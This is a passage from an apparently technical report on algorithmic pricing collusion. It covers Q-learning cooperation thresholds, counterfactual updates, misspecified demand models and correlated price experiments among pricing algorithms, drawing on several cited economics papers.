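dQ(C)/dt = α(ε/2) [g + εg/2 + δQ(D) − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [2 + εg/2 − (1 − δ)Q(D)].

The factors in front of the brackets matter most. With ε = 0.1, a player that prefers cooperation updates its estimate of cooperation nineteen times as often as its estimate of defection. Once it prefers defection, the ratio reverses. For g = 1.8, the average payoffs are:

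| Both players prefer | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.51 (95% of periods) | 3.71 (5% of periods) |
| Defection | 1.89 (5% of periods) | 2.09 (95% of periods) |

Defection pays 0.20 more than cooperation in both rows. But a player's estimate of cooperation comes mostly from the top row and its estimate of defection mostly from the bottom row, so cooperation can look better.

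### The threshold for cooperation

For two players with identical starting values, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the outcome depends on whether ε is above or below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

If ε is at or above this threshold, play always settles on defection. If ε is below it, some starting values lead to defection, but others lead to a state in which each player's two estimates are equal. In that state, the players divide their time between the two actions and prefer cooperation at least half the time.

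The threshold is 0.18 for g = 1.2, 0.42 for g = 1.5 and 0.67 for g = 1.8. It does not depend on the step size or the discount factor. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 0.1 or lower. With ε = 0.1, a small benefit from cooperation is enough, since the cooperative state exists whenever g exceeds about 1.105.

Rearranging the condition for cooperation gives

g(1 − ε + ε²/2) > 1.

The expression in brackets is the probability that two players who prefer the same action also take the same action in a given period. More experimentation makes such matches rarer. If we call this probability m and repeat the calculation for any prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T > R > P > S, the condition becomes

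m(R − P) > (1 − m)(T − S).

In the two-price duopoly, with profits in the ratio 51 : 48 : 45 : 40, this condition becomes 3m > 11(1 − m), which holds if ε is below about 0.24. With ε = 0.1, both firms prefer the high price 93% of the time in the cooperative state, which gives a profit-gain index of 0.86.

In the sharing game with g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the players prefer cooperation about 99% of the time. Multiplying their estimates by 1 − δ converts them to payoffs per period, and on this scale the estimates for cooperation and defection both settle at 3.509. While the players prefer cooperation, they try defection in 5% of periods and earn an average of 0.201 more than this, so defection's estimate rises slowly. While they prefer defection, they defect in 95% of periods and earn 1.419 less than the estimate, so it falls quickly. One period of preferring defection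 cancels the rise from about 134 periods of preferring cooperation, so the players prefer cooperation in about 134 periods out of 135. Counting random trials, each player cooperates about 94% of the time.

### How the estimates become coupled

A short run with an ordinary step size shows how the players come to switch together. The run uses g = 1.8, α = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, so a lone defector earns 3.8 and its partner 1.8, while two cooperators earn 3.6 each and two defectors earn 2 each. Both players have been cooperating for a long time, and their estimates are close to 35. A few lucky random trials have just raised player A's estimate of defection above its estimate of cooperation, and no more random trials occur.

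| Period | A | B | A's estimates (cooperate / defect) | B's estimates (cooperate / defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 35.10 / 35.11 | 35.10 / 35.05 |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 35.10 / 35.12 | 35.01 / 35.05 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 35.10 / 35.05 | 35.01 / 34.97 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 35.10 / 35.05 | 35.02 / 34.97 |

In period 1, A earns a lot by defecting and B earns little by cooperating, so B switches to defection. In period 2, both defect and earn only 2. Each player's estimate for defection then falls below its estimate for cooperation, so both return to cooperation in the same period. A never cooperated while B was defecting, so A's estimate for cooperation still reflects the time when both cooperated.

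Defection then takes a while to look attractive again. In period 2, A's estimate of defection fell by about 0.08. Each later experiment against a cooperating partner raises that estimate by less than 0.02, and A experiments with defection only about once in twenty periods.

Spontaneous coupling arises this way, without any threat or punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza still count it as a form of collusion, using a broader definition than this report does. They argue that an observer could not distinguish the outcome from one in which firms with imperfect information about each other use punishments to keep prices high.

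### Simulations and unequal starting values

Banchio and Mantegazza observed cycles of cooperation in simulations that used the ordinary learning rule, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each run lasted 100,000 periods. The players ended at mutual defection when g was low, but when it was high, the share of time they preferred cooperation was close to the formula's prediction. All the runs started with estimates above anything the players could earn, so they do not show how often other starting values would lead to cooperation.

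The proof assumes that both players start with the same estimates. In the continuous-time equations, those estimates then stay equal, but random experiments make real learners' estimates differ almost immediately. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore examined unequal starting estimates numerically. The equations became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew until the paths no longer resembled each other. The equations also no longer had a resting point at which both players were indifferent between the two actions. But in the path that Banchio and Mantegazza plotted, the players still spent over 90% of the time close to indifference and continued to cycle between cooperation and defection.

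For the game that Wunder and colleagues simulated, the symmetric calculation predicts an average payoff of about 2.85 for each player, while their two learners earned 2.75 and 2.45. By this rough check, the calculation overstates how well coupled learners do, especially the lower earner, but most of the gain over mutual defection remains.

The simulations agree less well with the theory when cooperation brings only a small benefit. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) simulated the same game over a grid of values for g and for each player's ε. With g = 1.7 and ε = 0.1, the estimates from a thousand runs formed two clusters, one high and one low, as the theory predicts when some runs become coupled and others settle on defection. But Conjeaud detected no coupling at any exploration rate when g was below 1.4, although the formula predicts that players prefer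 cooperation 86% of the time in a state at g = 1.2 and ε = 0.1.

Conjeaud suggests that the method of detection may be responsible. The simulations' use of a step of 0.1, rather than an infinitely small one, may also be a reason. For low g, the cooperative state is close to the region from which players slide into defection, and a few unlucky payoffs could push them into it. Until someone tests this, the threshold is more reliable for predicting when coupling is impossible than when it will happen. Conjeaud also found coupling less often when the two players had very different exploration rates.

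Coupling can also divide up a market without raising any posted price. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers bidding for three search keywords: each advertiser's brand name and a neutral term. Each keyword had its own second-price auction, in which the winner pays the higher of the losing bid and a reserve price. The programs decided only which keywords to bid on, and the dominant strategy was to bid on all three.

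In 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on its rival's brand name. This doubled each advertiser's expected gain from 0.3 to 0.6 per round, because it could buy its own brand name at the reserve price. Occasionally, an advertiser found by experimenting that bidding on its rival's brand name was profitable, and both advertisers bid on everything for a while before withdrawing again. In more than half the runs, they settled on the dominant strategy.

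### Equal learning rates

The exploration rate matters because it determines how unevenly a player learns about its actions. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this unevenness itself causes cooperation. In any prisoner's dilemma, some combinations of unequal learning rates produce a cooperative resting point for a broad class of learning rules that includes Q-learning. A learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate learns its dominant action, whatever rules its opponents use, as long as they keep trying all their actions. If the action is strictly dominant, the opponents don't need to experiment.

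A counterfactual update equalises the rates, since it revises every estimate each period. In the sharing game, defection would always have earned 2 − g more than cooperation. Both updates also include the same discounted future value, which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

new [Q(D) − Q(C)] = (1 − α) × old [Q(D) − Q(C)] + α(2 − g).

The equation no longer contains the opponent's behaviour. With g = 1.8 and α = 0.05, a player that starts with cooperation ahead by 10 prefers defection after 77 periods and never switches back. This calculation is exact for steps of ordinary size and does not rely on the continuous-time approximation.

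When no action is dominant, there is a weaker guarantee. If all players use epsilon-greedy rules with equal learning rates and a small ε, they learn only actions that survive iterated elimination of those strictly dominated by another single action. A similar guarantee holds for mean-based algorithms that use counterfactual averages. This result extends it to learners with constant step sizes, but only in the continuous-time limit.

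Sample averages come closer to equal learning rates than constant steps do, because they give a rarely tried price a larger step. If a firm charges every price for a steady share of the time, the larger step offsets the rarer trials. This may help explain why the epsilon-greedy sellers in Bichler and colleagues' simulations, which used sample averages, ended near the Nash price. The theorem does not cover these sellers, because its learning rates can depend on the current estimates but not on how often a firm has tried each price.

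### Pricing with and without counterfactual updates

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, tested the effect of counterfactual updates when two firms choose from a list of 100 prices up to 10. The firms sell identical products and have a unit cost of 2. If the lower price is at most 10, customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, or half a unit from each if the prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10, and the two Nash prices on the list are 2.03 and 2.13.

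Both firms used a constant step of 0.1, put no weight on future profits and had no memory of past prices. They never tried prices at random (ε = 0). Their starting profit estimates were random numbers between 10 and 20, more than any price could earn, so each firm kept switching to untried prices as its estimates for the tried ones fell.

| Over 100 runs | Each firm updates only the price it charged | Each firm updates all prices |
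|---|---|---|
| Final price | Median 8.34, lowest 5.06 | 2.13 in every run |
| Time until prices stopped changing | Up to about 4,600 periods | About 105 periods |

Suppose both firms charge about 8.3 and earn about 3.2 each. A firm that cut its price by one step would take the whole market and earn about 6.2. But its profit estimate for that lower price may date from periods when its rival charged even less and the firm sold nothing. If the estimate is below 3.2, a firm following the greedy rule never tries that price again. With counterfactual updates, the firm learns after one period at 8.3 that the lower price would have earned more.

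Random trials are another possible remedy, and they require no knowledge of demand or of the rival's price. Asker and colleagues let firms experiment for twice as long as the basic algorithm needed to settle, then switched the experiments off and let prices settle again. Prices fell only to a limited extent, and the firms bore the cost of charging random prices while they experimented. This does not contradict the threshold in the sharing game, which applies to experiments that continue forever.

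A firm that doesn't know its demand curve can still assume that it would sell at least as much at a lower price and no more at a higher one. If it sold half a unit at 8.3, it would have sold at least half a unit at 8.2, so an estimate of zero profit at 8.2 must be wrong. Asker and colleagues had firms correct every estimate that conflicted with the latest sale. This correction reduced prices far more than experiments did, and it took less computation.

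Asker and colleagues argue that a commercial pricing program would probably use at least this much information, which makes the basic algorithm a poor model of real software. That is plausible, but a firm can do the full counterfactual update only if it knows its demand and sees its rivals' prices. Some auction platforms supply this feedback. Competition also reduces the problem, since five firms using the basic algorithm showed little tendency to settle on prices above the competitive level.

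### When experiments become extremely rare

The cooperative cycles appear when the learning steps shrink towards zero while ε stays fixed. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, instead keep the learning steps fixed and let ε shrink towards zero. They study a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, price competition in which the cheapest seller serves everyone, and first- and second-price auctions.

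Without experiments, two learners always end up repeating the same action as each other, which can be any action on the list. Rare experiments move them between these resting states. Xu and Zhao prove that a series of single experiments, spaced far enough apart for the learners to settle, can lead from any resting state above the Nash price to the Nash state. To leave the Nash state, both firms have to experiment in the same period, which has a probability of order ε². As ε falls, leaving becomes far less likely than arriving, and the share of time spent in the Nash state tends to 1. Economists call such a state stochastically stable.

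This seems to contradict Wunder and colleagues, who found that cooperation increases as ε falls. The results differ because of whether the step size or ε goes to zero first. With infinitely small steps, a lucky series of experiments by one player hardly changes its estimates, so chance cannot break the cycle. With a fixed step, such a series can change them a lot, and one will occur if the learners play for long enough.

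Convergence to the Nash price may take extremely long. Xu and Zhao simulated two firms with 100 possible prices and found that the time to reach it grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. They attribute the delay to how Q-learning accounts for future profits. When a firm tries a low price, it adds the discounted value of its best price to the profit it has just earned, so even an unprofitable trial can raise the low price's estimate. Firms later undercut each other down to that price, find that it is worth less than estimated, and jump back to higher prices together. Each episode lowers the inflated estimates, but further random trials raise them again.

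Xu and Zhao approximate this as a random walk towards the Nash state. If the average movement is towards that state, the expected time to reach it grows in proportion to the distance. If the average movement is away from it, the time grows exponentially. The average movement was away from the Nash state when both firms explored at random and the discount factor was high. Stopping one of the firms from testing unprofitable prices was enough to make the convergence time manageable. At a discount factor of 0.75, as the step size shrank, the time to convergence first rose, then fell sharply, then rose again.

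Xu and Zhao call coupling "the appearance rather than the essence" of high prices among memoryless learners. They argue that the learners make hidden progress towards the Nash price during every cycle, but random trials keep undoing it. Their theorem shows that such high prices need not last forever. However, their limit does not describe a firm with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05 well, because the firm experiments too often. The small-step formula predicted the behaviour of such learners over 100,000 periods.

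In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) also studies what happens as experiments die out. He derives a closed-form condition for whether players learn to cooperate or defect, which depends only on the learning rate and the payoffs. The outcome also depends on how players explore. According to Conjeaud's summary, epsilon-greedy players can only end at mutual defection, while players who use logit exploration may cooperate under some payoffs and learning rates.

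Under logit exploration, a player tries an action less often the further its estimated value is below the best one. Xu and Zhao point out that after a bad spell of mutual defection, the estimate for defection may be so low that the players almost never try it again. Epsilon-greedy exploration tries every action equally often, however low its estimate. Memory also changes the result. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that cooperation can dominate in the long run among learners that remember the previous round, even if they never stop experimenting.

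### When firms choose their own exploration rates

If high exploration rates prevent coupling, firms have a reason to avoid them, but a firm may also gain by exploring more than its rival. Conjeaud analyses this choice as a two-stage game in which each firm sets its own constant ε and the two programs then play forever. A firm's payoff is its long-run average profit.

Conjeaud proves that every equilibrium of this game without randomisation is collusive, in the wide sense that both firms earn more than at the Nash price. The proof relies on what a firm can secure by choosing ε = 0:

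- If its rival experiments, both programs eventually prefer the low price. The firm with ε = 0 then always charges it and gains whenever the rival tries a higher price. In the two-price duopoly, with a rival at ε = 0.1, it earns 45.3 on average and the rival 44.75, against 45 at the Nash price.
- If its rival also chooses ε = 0, some starting values leave both programs permanently at a high price, and none leaves them below the Nash profit in the long run. Averaged over random starting values, both firms earn more than at the Nash price.

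Either firm can always secure more than the Nash profit, so neither would accept less in equilibrium. Therefore, ε = 0 for both firms is an equilibrium, because a firm that deviated would be the loser in the first case.

The theorem does not establish how large the gain is, and the profit of 45.3 in the example is only a tenth of the way from Nash to monopoly profit. The theorem also assumes that firms care only about the distant future, so it ignores profits they might lose while the programs are still learning.

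In Conjeaud's simulations with 15 prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, there was a second equilibrium in which both firms experimented. Their exploration rates were higher than would have maximised their joint profit, which lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

The sharing game shows why firms explore more than is best for them jointly. A player with a higher ε discovers sooner that defection pays, and it can exploit its partner until the partner discovers this too. It also defects at random more often while both prefer cooperation. But a higher ε also shortens the cooperative phases, and they disappear if a player raises it too far. With g = 1.8, the equilibrium exploration rate for two players averaged about 0.08, far below the 0.67 at which cooperation becomes impossible.

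With more players, each bears a smaller share of the damage its own experiments do to cooperation. In Conjeaud's simulations, equilibrium payoffs fell towards the Nash level as the number of players grew. They also fell well below what the same players would have earned if all had kept the exploration rate from the two-player case.

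## Proofs for firms that leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates

A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each price can end up with poor estimates for the prices it seldom charges. A firm that fits a demand curve has less trouble with this, because every sale helps to estimate the whole curve, but the curve may have the wrong form. The oblivious firm in the duopoly fits the line q = a − bp, while its sales follow q = 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where r is the rival's price. No choice of a and b is right for every r, and more data cannot change that. If the firm settles on a line, the line will be wrong, and the firm's price will depend on which wrong line it is.

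### The least-wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo (2014) introduced the general concept of a Berk–Nash equilibrium in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each player's action is a best reply given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting data as well as its model allows. Fit is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its probability under the model, weighted by how often each outcome really occurs. The divergence is zero if the model is right and large if common outcomes look unlikely under the model. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner with a wrong model comes to believe the version of it with the smallest divergence. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin but considers only a 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% chance of heads will end up believing in 60%.

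If sales contain normally distributed noise with a known variance, the line with the smallest divergence is the one with the smallest average squared error, so an ordinary least-squares regression finds the least-wrong line. But a firm's line determines its price, its price affects the data, and the data determine its next line. At a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the line fitted to the data leads the firm to charge the same price again.

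Self-confirming equilibrium, an older concept, covers a different kind of mistake. Players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose that an informed firm, whose equation includes r, and its rival have always changed their prices together and kept them equal. The correct equation, q = 2.5 − p + 0.4r, and the incorrect equation, q = 2.5 − 0.6p, then fit the firm's data equally well. If the firm believes the incorrect one, it charges the monopoly price of 2.0833 and never sees evidence against its belief. It could detect the error by making a few price changes that its rival did not match.

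An oblivious firm would not learn true demand from the same experiments, because its equation leaves out the rival's price. The experiments would change its estimate of b, but that estimate would still depend on how the two prices happened to move. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a learner with a misspecified model can remain wrong even if it never stops experimenting.

Without any experiments, the Berk–Nash definition rules out very little. If both firms always charge 1.80, each sells 1.42 units on average, and every line through that one point fits equally well. The line with a slope of −0.79 makes 1.80 the best price. The same argument works for any other common price at which the firms sell something, so all of these prices are Berk–Nash equilibria as long as the firms are willing to consider any slope. Price variation is needed to select one of them.

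### When learning reaches an equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They also show that players can reach any given equilibrium, but to do so they assume that players care only about their current payoff and make optimisation mistakes that disappear over time. Neither result implies that behaviour has to settle.

The monopolist in Yaw Nyarko's 1991 model never settles on one price. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) works through a version in which the monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 or 2 units, respectively. The true demand line is 42 − 4p, where p is the price. The monopolist assumes an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between −3 and −3.5, and both ranges exclude the true values.

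- If it always charges 2, the line that fits best is 40 − 3p. This predicts sales of 10 at the higher price and revenue of 100, compared with 68 now, so the monopolist switches to 10.
- If it always charges 10, the lines that fit best predict sales of at least 26 at the lower price and revenue of more than 50, compared with 20 now, so it switches back.

The price keeps changing, but the share of periods spent at each price converges. The monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36, just often enough to keep the two prices looking equally profitable under its estimates.

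In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) study a single learner with a finite list of actions. They call an equilibrium uniformly strict if its action is the only best reply to every belief that best fits the data the action generates. They show that a learner with suitable starting beliefs converges to such an equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The constant price of 1.80 is not uniformly strict, because other prices are optimal for other demand lines through the same point.

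The usual models of learning in games also assume that each player treats the other learners' behaviour as stationary. Esponda and Pouzo defend this simplification by arguing that it becomes approximately true if play settles, and that without it players would have to model how others learn, what others believe about how they learn, and so on without end.

The master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies cautious players who suspect that their own models are wrong. It defines a self-confirming steady state for them and proves that one exists under certain conditions. A Nash equilibrium in which these players randomise need not be self-confirming, and better feedback leaves fewer self-confirming outcomes. These results do not show that learning leads to such steady states. They also do not fit the oblivious firm well, because it trusts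 its estimated demand line completely.

### How the omitted price biases the slope

To find where oblivious firms end up, we have to specify how they vary their prices. Let each firm have a main price, called its focal price, and in every period charge slightly more or slightly less than this. The firm then regresses its sales on its own price. The slope from a least-squares regression is the covariance of sales and price, divided by the variance of price. Since sales are 2.5 − p + 0.4r plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the experiments,

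estimated slope = [−Var(p) + 0.4 Cov(p, r)] / Var(p) = −1 + 0.4λ,

where λ = Cov(p, r) / Var(p). The number λ is the average rise in the rival's price that accompanies a rise of 1 in the firm's own price. If λ is positive, customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

The fitted line passes through the firm's average price and average sales. Revenue along a line peaks where sales equal the price times the steepness of the line. If both firms have a focal price of p, average sales are 2.5 − 0.6p, so neither firm wants to move when

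2.5 − 0.6p = (1 − 0.4λ)p,

which gives

p = 2.5 / (2 − 0.4(1 + λ)).

| λ | Estimated slope | Resting price | Profit-gain index Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 1.389 | −0.78 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.5625 (Nash) | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.786 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.083 (monopoly) | 1 |

With λ = 1, every experiment measures what happens when both firms raise their prices together, which is what a single owner of both would want to know. The rival's price changes only add noise when λ = 0. The firm's demand equation is still wrong because it omits the rival's price, but its slope is correct, and so is the price the firm sets.

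If we ignore noise, the firms' prices converge quickly. If the firms start at the Nash price with λ = 0.5 and move all the way to the best price under their latest estimated demand line, their focal prices go from 1.5625 to 1.758, then to 1.782 and 1.785.

The two firms can have different values of λ. If the correlation between their experiments is 0.5 but A's price swings are twice as wide as B's, A's λ is 0.25 and B's is 1. B has the larger bias because its rival's swings are large relative to its own. The bias raises the prices at which both firms settle, to 1.736 for A and 1.997 for B. A earns 2.71 per period, more than its share of the monopoly profit, while B earns 2.39, less than it would at the Nash price.

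### Convergence to conjectural variations

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove that sellers converge to these resting prices. Their theorem allows any number of sellers, demand that is not linear, and sellers who see some of their rivals' prices. Each seller repeats three steps:

1. For a batch of periods, charge the focal price plus a small experimental deviation.
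2. At the end of the batch, regress sales on the seller's own price and on the rivals' prices that it can see, using only data from that batch.
3. Find the price that would maximise revenue along the fitted line, with the observed rivals at their average prices, and move the focal price part or all of the way towards it.

Over time, the batches get longer and the deviations get smaller. The deviations must shrink slowly enough for the extra observations to outweigh the loss of price variation, or noise would make the slope impossible to estimate accurately. The expected distance between the focal prices and the resting prices then tends to zero.

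The resting prices form a conjectural-variations equilibrium, an idea that goes back to Arthur Bowley in 1924. Each firm sets its price expecting that if it raises the price by 1, a rival's price will rise by some amount A. If A is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium. If A is 1 for both firms in the duopoly, they charge the monopoly price. Critics have long objected that the theory does not explain where these expectations come from, and that the expectations need not match how rivals respond.

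The sellers in Light and Wang have no such expectations and may not even know who their rivals are, but their biased slope estimates make them price as if they had those expectations. If they see no rivals' prices, A equals λ. This gives the old theory a foundation that does not depend on sellers' beliefs about rivals.

A more flexible demand curve would not remove the bias. As Light and Wang explain, a seller that doesn't see r can learn at most its average sales at each of its own prices, and this average depends on what its rivals tended to charge when it set that price. An epsilon-greedy learner that averages its profits has the same problem. With two prices, λ is the share of A's high-price periods in which B also charged the high price, minus the same share for A's low-price periods. In the example where these shares were 90% and 20%, λ was 0.7, and A wrongly preferred the high price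 without fitting a line.

#### Stability and speed

Convergence requires that the recommended price not react too strongly to current prices. For linear demand and non-negative values of A, this holds if, for every seller, the effects of rivals' prices on its sales, each multiplied by (1 + 3A), add up to less than twice the effect of its own price. In the duopoly, the condition is 0.4(1 + 3λ) < 2, or λ < 4/3, which always holds if the firms' price swings are equally wide. For logit demand, the condition usually holds when no seller's market share is too large. If A is 0 and customers are equally sensitive to all prices, shares below 60% are enough.

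If the condition fails, prices might cycle or have several possible points where they settle, but the same bias still determines how they move. In the long run, a seller whose price is not at the edge of its permitted range raises it when the conjectural-variations formula implies that a rise would increase profit, and lowers it when the formula implies that a cut would.

Light and Wang also prove that the mean squared error of the price falls in proportion to T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of periods. The typical error therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about sixteen times as many periods. Convergence is this slow because large price experiments cause errors if the demand curve bends, while small ones make its slope hard to distinguish from noise. The T^(−1/2) rate matches the best known for related learning problems, but its constant depends on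 the market, so the rate alone can't be used to predict how many days or weeks convergence will take.

#### Prices below the Nash level

A seller that includes a rival's price in its regression no longer attributes the effect of that price to its own price, so the corresponding A is 0. If all sellers see and include every rival's price, they reach the Nash equilibrium even when their experiments are correlated, as long as prices do not move exactly together. If they did, the regression could not separate their effects.

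Seeing only some rivals' prices can have a stranger effect. Light and Wang consider a market in which small sellers see the major seller's price but not each other's, while the major seller sees every price. Suppose there are two small sellers, and each of the three sellers has sales of 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.2 times each rival's price. The Nash price is still 1.5625. Assume that all price experiments are equally wide, and that each small seller's experiments have a correlation of 0.6 with the major seller's and 0.2 with the other small seller's.

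Once a small seller controls for the major seller's price, the other small seller's price moves by

(0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = −0.25

for each unit of its own. The link through the major seller would imply a correlation of 0.36 between the two small sellers, but the actual correlation is only 0.2, so what remains is negative. Each small seller estimates a slope of −1.05 instead of −1 and believes its customers to be more sensitive than they are. The small sellers settle at 1.519 and the major seller at 1.554, all below the Nash price, although every pair of experiments has a positive correlation.

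Prices would be above the Nash level if none of these sellers could see any rival's price, below it under the partial monitoring just described, and equal to it if every seller could see all rivals' prices. Better information therefore does not move prices steadily towards the competitive level.

#### Independent experiments and imitation

If the sellers' experiments are independent of each other, λ is 0 and the theorem gives the Nash equilibrium, even though every seller ignores its rivals' prices when estimating demand. Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) reached the same conclusion for identical sellers with linear demand. According to the summary in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, their firms' prices end up above the Nash price only if the firms also imitate each other's prices. In the duopoly, imitation would affect prices through λ if the firms copied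 each other quickly enough for their prices to move together within the data each one uses. Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also derive a condition under which two oblivious firms converge to the Nash equilibrium, and they identify correlated exploration as one cause of higher prices.

These results strongly support independent experiments. An oblivious firm does not need to know its rivals' prices, or even have the right equation, as long as its experiments are unrelated to theirs. However, Wu and Zeevi point out that Light and Wang, and Yang and colleagues, both assume that the correlations between sellers' prices converge. The proofs derive the price from a given λ but do not explain why λ would be 0 in one market and 0.5 in another. Even if the experiments were independent, a firm that fits its line to its whole price history instead of the latest batch can have a positive λ because focal prices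 drifted together.

### Bandits that fall into step

In some cases the learning rule itself produces the correlation. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, simulated two sellers that each used a version of UCB, the rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried prices. Neither seller accounted for its rival's price. A seller's sales were 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r, where p was its own price and r its rival's, so the Nash price was 0.4 and the monopoly price 0.8. The sellers chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. Each simulation ran for two million periods, and they measured prices over the last thousand.

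Long-run prices depended on the noise in the profits that the sellers observed. When the noise could be up to ten times as large as the strongest possible signal, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price. When it was at most a tenth of that signal, they were statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price. A single owner using the same algorithm for both products ended up at a price of 0.8 whatever the noise, so noisy profits did not generally lead the algorithm to the wrong price. The pattern was the same with logit demand and with another rule that ranks prices by an index.

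Noise matters because two copies of UCB with the same records choose the same price, apart from ties. Without noise, their records stay the same, so they can test every price without ever testing one against a rival charging a different price. Noise gives the sellers different results at the same price, so their records and experiments diverge. In the simulations, the sellers' long-run prices looked independent when noise was high and correlated when it was low.

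The formula for regression-based sellers also gives the right limits for this market. With these demand figures, the resting price is 0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6λ), which is 0.4 at λ = 0 and 0.8 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 it is 0.533, a third above the Nash price, while the same λ in the earlier duopoly raises the price by only a seventh. The bias raises the price more here because the products are closer substitutes, so a larger share of each seller's sales depends on the price it ignores.

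The abstract of the published article gets the direction of the bias wrong when it states that the sellers' models "overestimate the own price sensitivity, resulting in higher prices". The true slope in this market is −0.9, and the slope the sellers would estimate is −0.9 + 0.6λ, which is closer to zero whenever λ is positive. At λ = 1 the estimate is −0.3, so a seller would underestimate its customers' sensitivity, expecting a price rise to lose it only a third of the sales it would actually lose if it alone raised its price. A seller that overestimated the sensitivity would charge less, as the small sellers in the previous example did. The main text refers to an "upward bias", which is correct if it refers to the signed slope, since −0.3 is higher than −0.9. That phrase is probably the source of the error in the abstract, which does not affect the simulations.

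Epsilon-greedy programs do not synchronize in quite this way, because each draws its experimental prices at random. Their greedy choices can still become coupled. Their experiments can also coincide if two sellers run the same software from the same random seed, because the draws would then not be independent.

### How common are correlated experiments?

Sellers who ignore their rivals may well be common, though the evidence is indirect. Hansen and colleagues cite Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), who studied best-selling products on Amazon and estimated that only 2.4% of sellers ran algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. But this figure does not show how many of the others used a learning program and how many set their prices by hand.

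Light and Wang list several reasons why independent sellers might experiment at the same time:

- Amazon limits how often outside software can send requests. In 2026 it also introduced fees for developers of such software, which depend partly on usage. Both encourage developers to update prices in batches, and these are likely to run at the same times of day.
- Many sellers use the same repricing services, which may change their clients' prices on a common schedule. A 2025 study by Musolff found that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night.
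- A change in demand across the market can lead many programs to discard their estimates and explore again.
- Sales events such as Black Friday lower many prices at once.

All of these concern timing, but λ also depends on the direction of price changes. Suppose the duopoly's firms always experiment in the same periods, but each tosses its own coin to decide whether to raise or lower its price. Their prices are then uncorrelated, λ is 0, and they reach the Nash price. Shared timing causes a bias if experiments tend to go in one direction. If each firm tries a higher price in 10% of periods and half of these trials coincide, λ is about 0.44 and the resting price is 1.758. Nightly resets fit this pattern if they usually raise prices.

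A looser connection has a smaller effect. Light and Wang model shared software as a common state that, when on, makes all the software's users more likely to try their higher price. If the state is on half the time, and each seller tries the higher price in 70% of periods when it is on and 30% when it is off, λ is 0.16. In the duopoly this gives a price of 1.628, an eighth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. With many rivals, the effect is even weaker if only a few of them use the same software, because each rival's λ is weighted by that rival's effect on the seller's sales.

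Sales events are harder to assess because customers buy more on those days for reasons other than price. The proof assumes that changes in demand are unrelated to the experiments. If prices are low when demand is high, a regression that ignores the event overstates the effect of the discount. Customers then look more sensitive to price than they are, which pushes prices down. Rivals' matching discounts push prices up, and either effect could be larger.

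Sellers also have no simple way to profit from the correlation. In two-seller examples by Light and Wang, watching a rival or experimenting more often could raise or lower a seller's revenue, depending on demand and on what the rival did. A repricing service or a platform that sees many sellers' data could coordinate experiments more easily, but Light and Wang note that deliberate coordination would raise separate legal questions.

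To measure λ in a real market, researchers would need records of which price changes were experiments, and Light and Wang leave this empirical work to others. Posted prices are a poor substitute. Hansen and colleagues reanalysed the Amazon data from the 2016 study and argue that the correlations between sellers' prices are consistent with their simulations. Shared costs, common changes in demand and ordinary price matching would also make prices move together, so these correlations do not show that sellers' experiments were synchronised.

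## Proofs for firms whose experiments fade or stop

A firm can estimate the slope of its demand only from sales at different prices. Once it settles on one price, it learns only how much it sells at that price. Its estimate of the slope then stops changing, even if the estimate is badly wrong.

Consider two oblivious firms, which fit demand lines to their own prices alone, in the duopoly where sales are q = 2.5 − p + 0.4r. Suppose that demand has no noise and that the firms open with these prices:

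| Period | A charges | B charges | A sells | B sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.886 | 1.886 | 1.369 | 1.369 |
| 2 | 1.786 | 1.686 | 1.389 | 1.529 |
| 3 | 1.686 | 1.786 | 1.529 | 1.389 |

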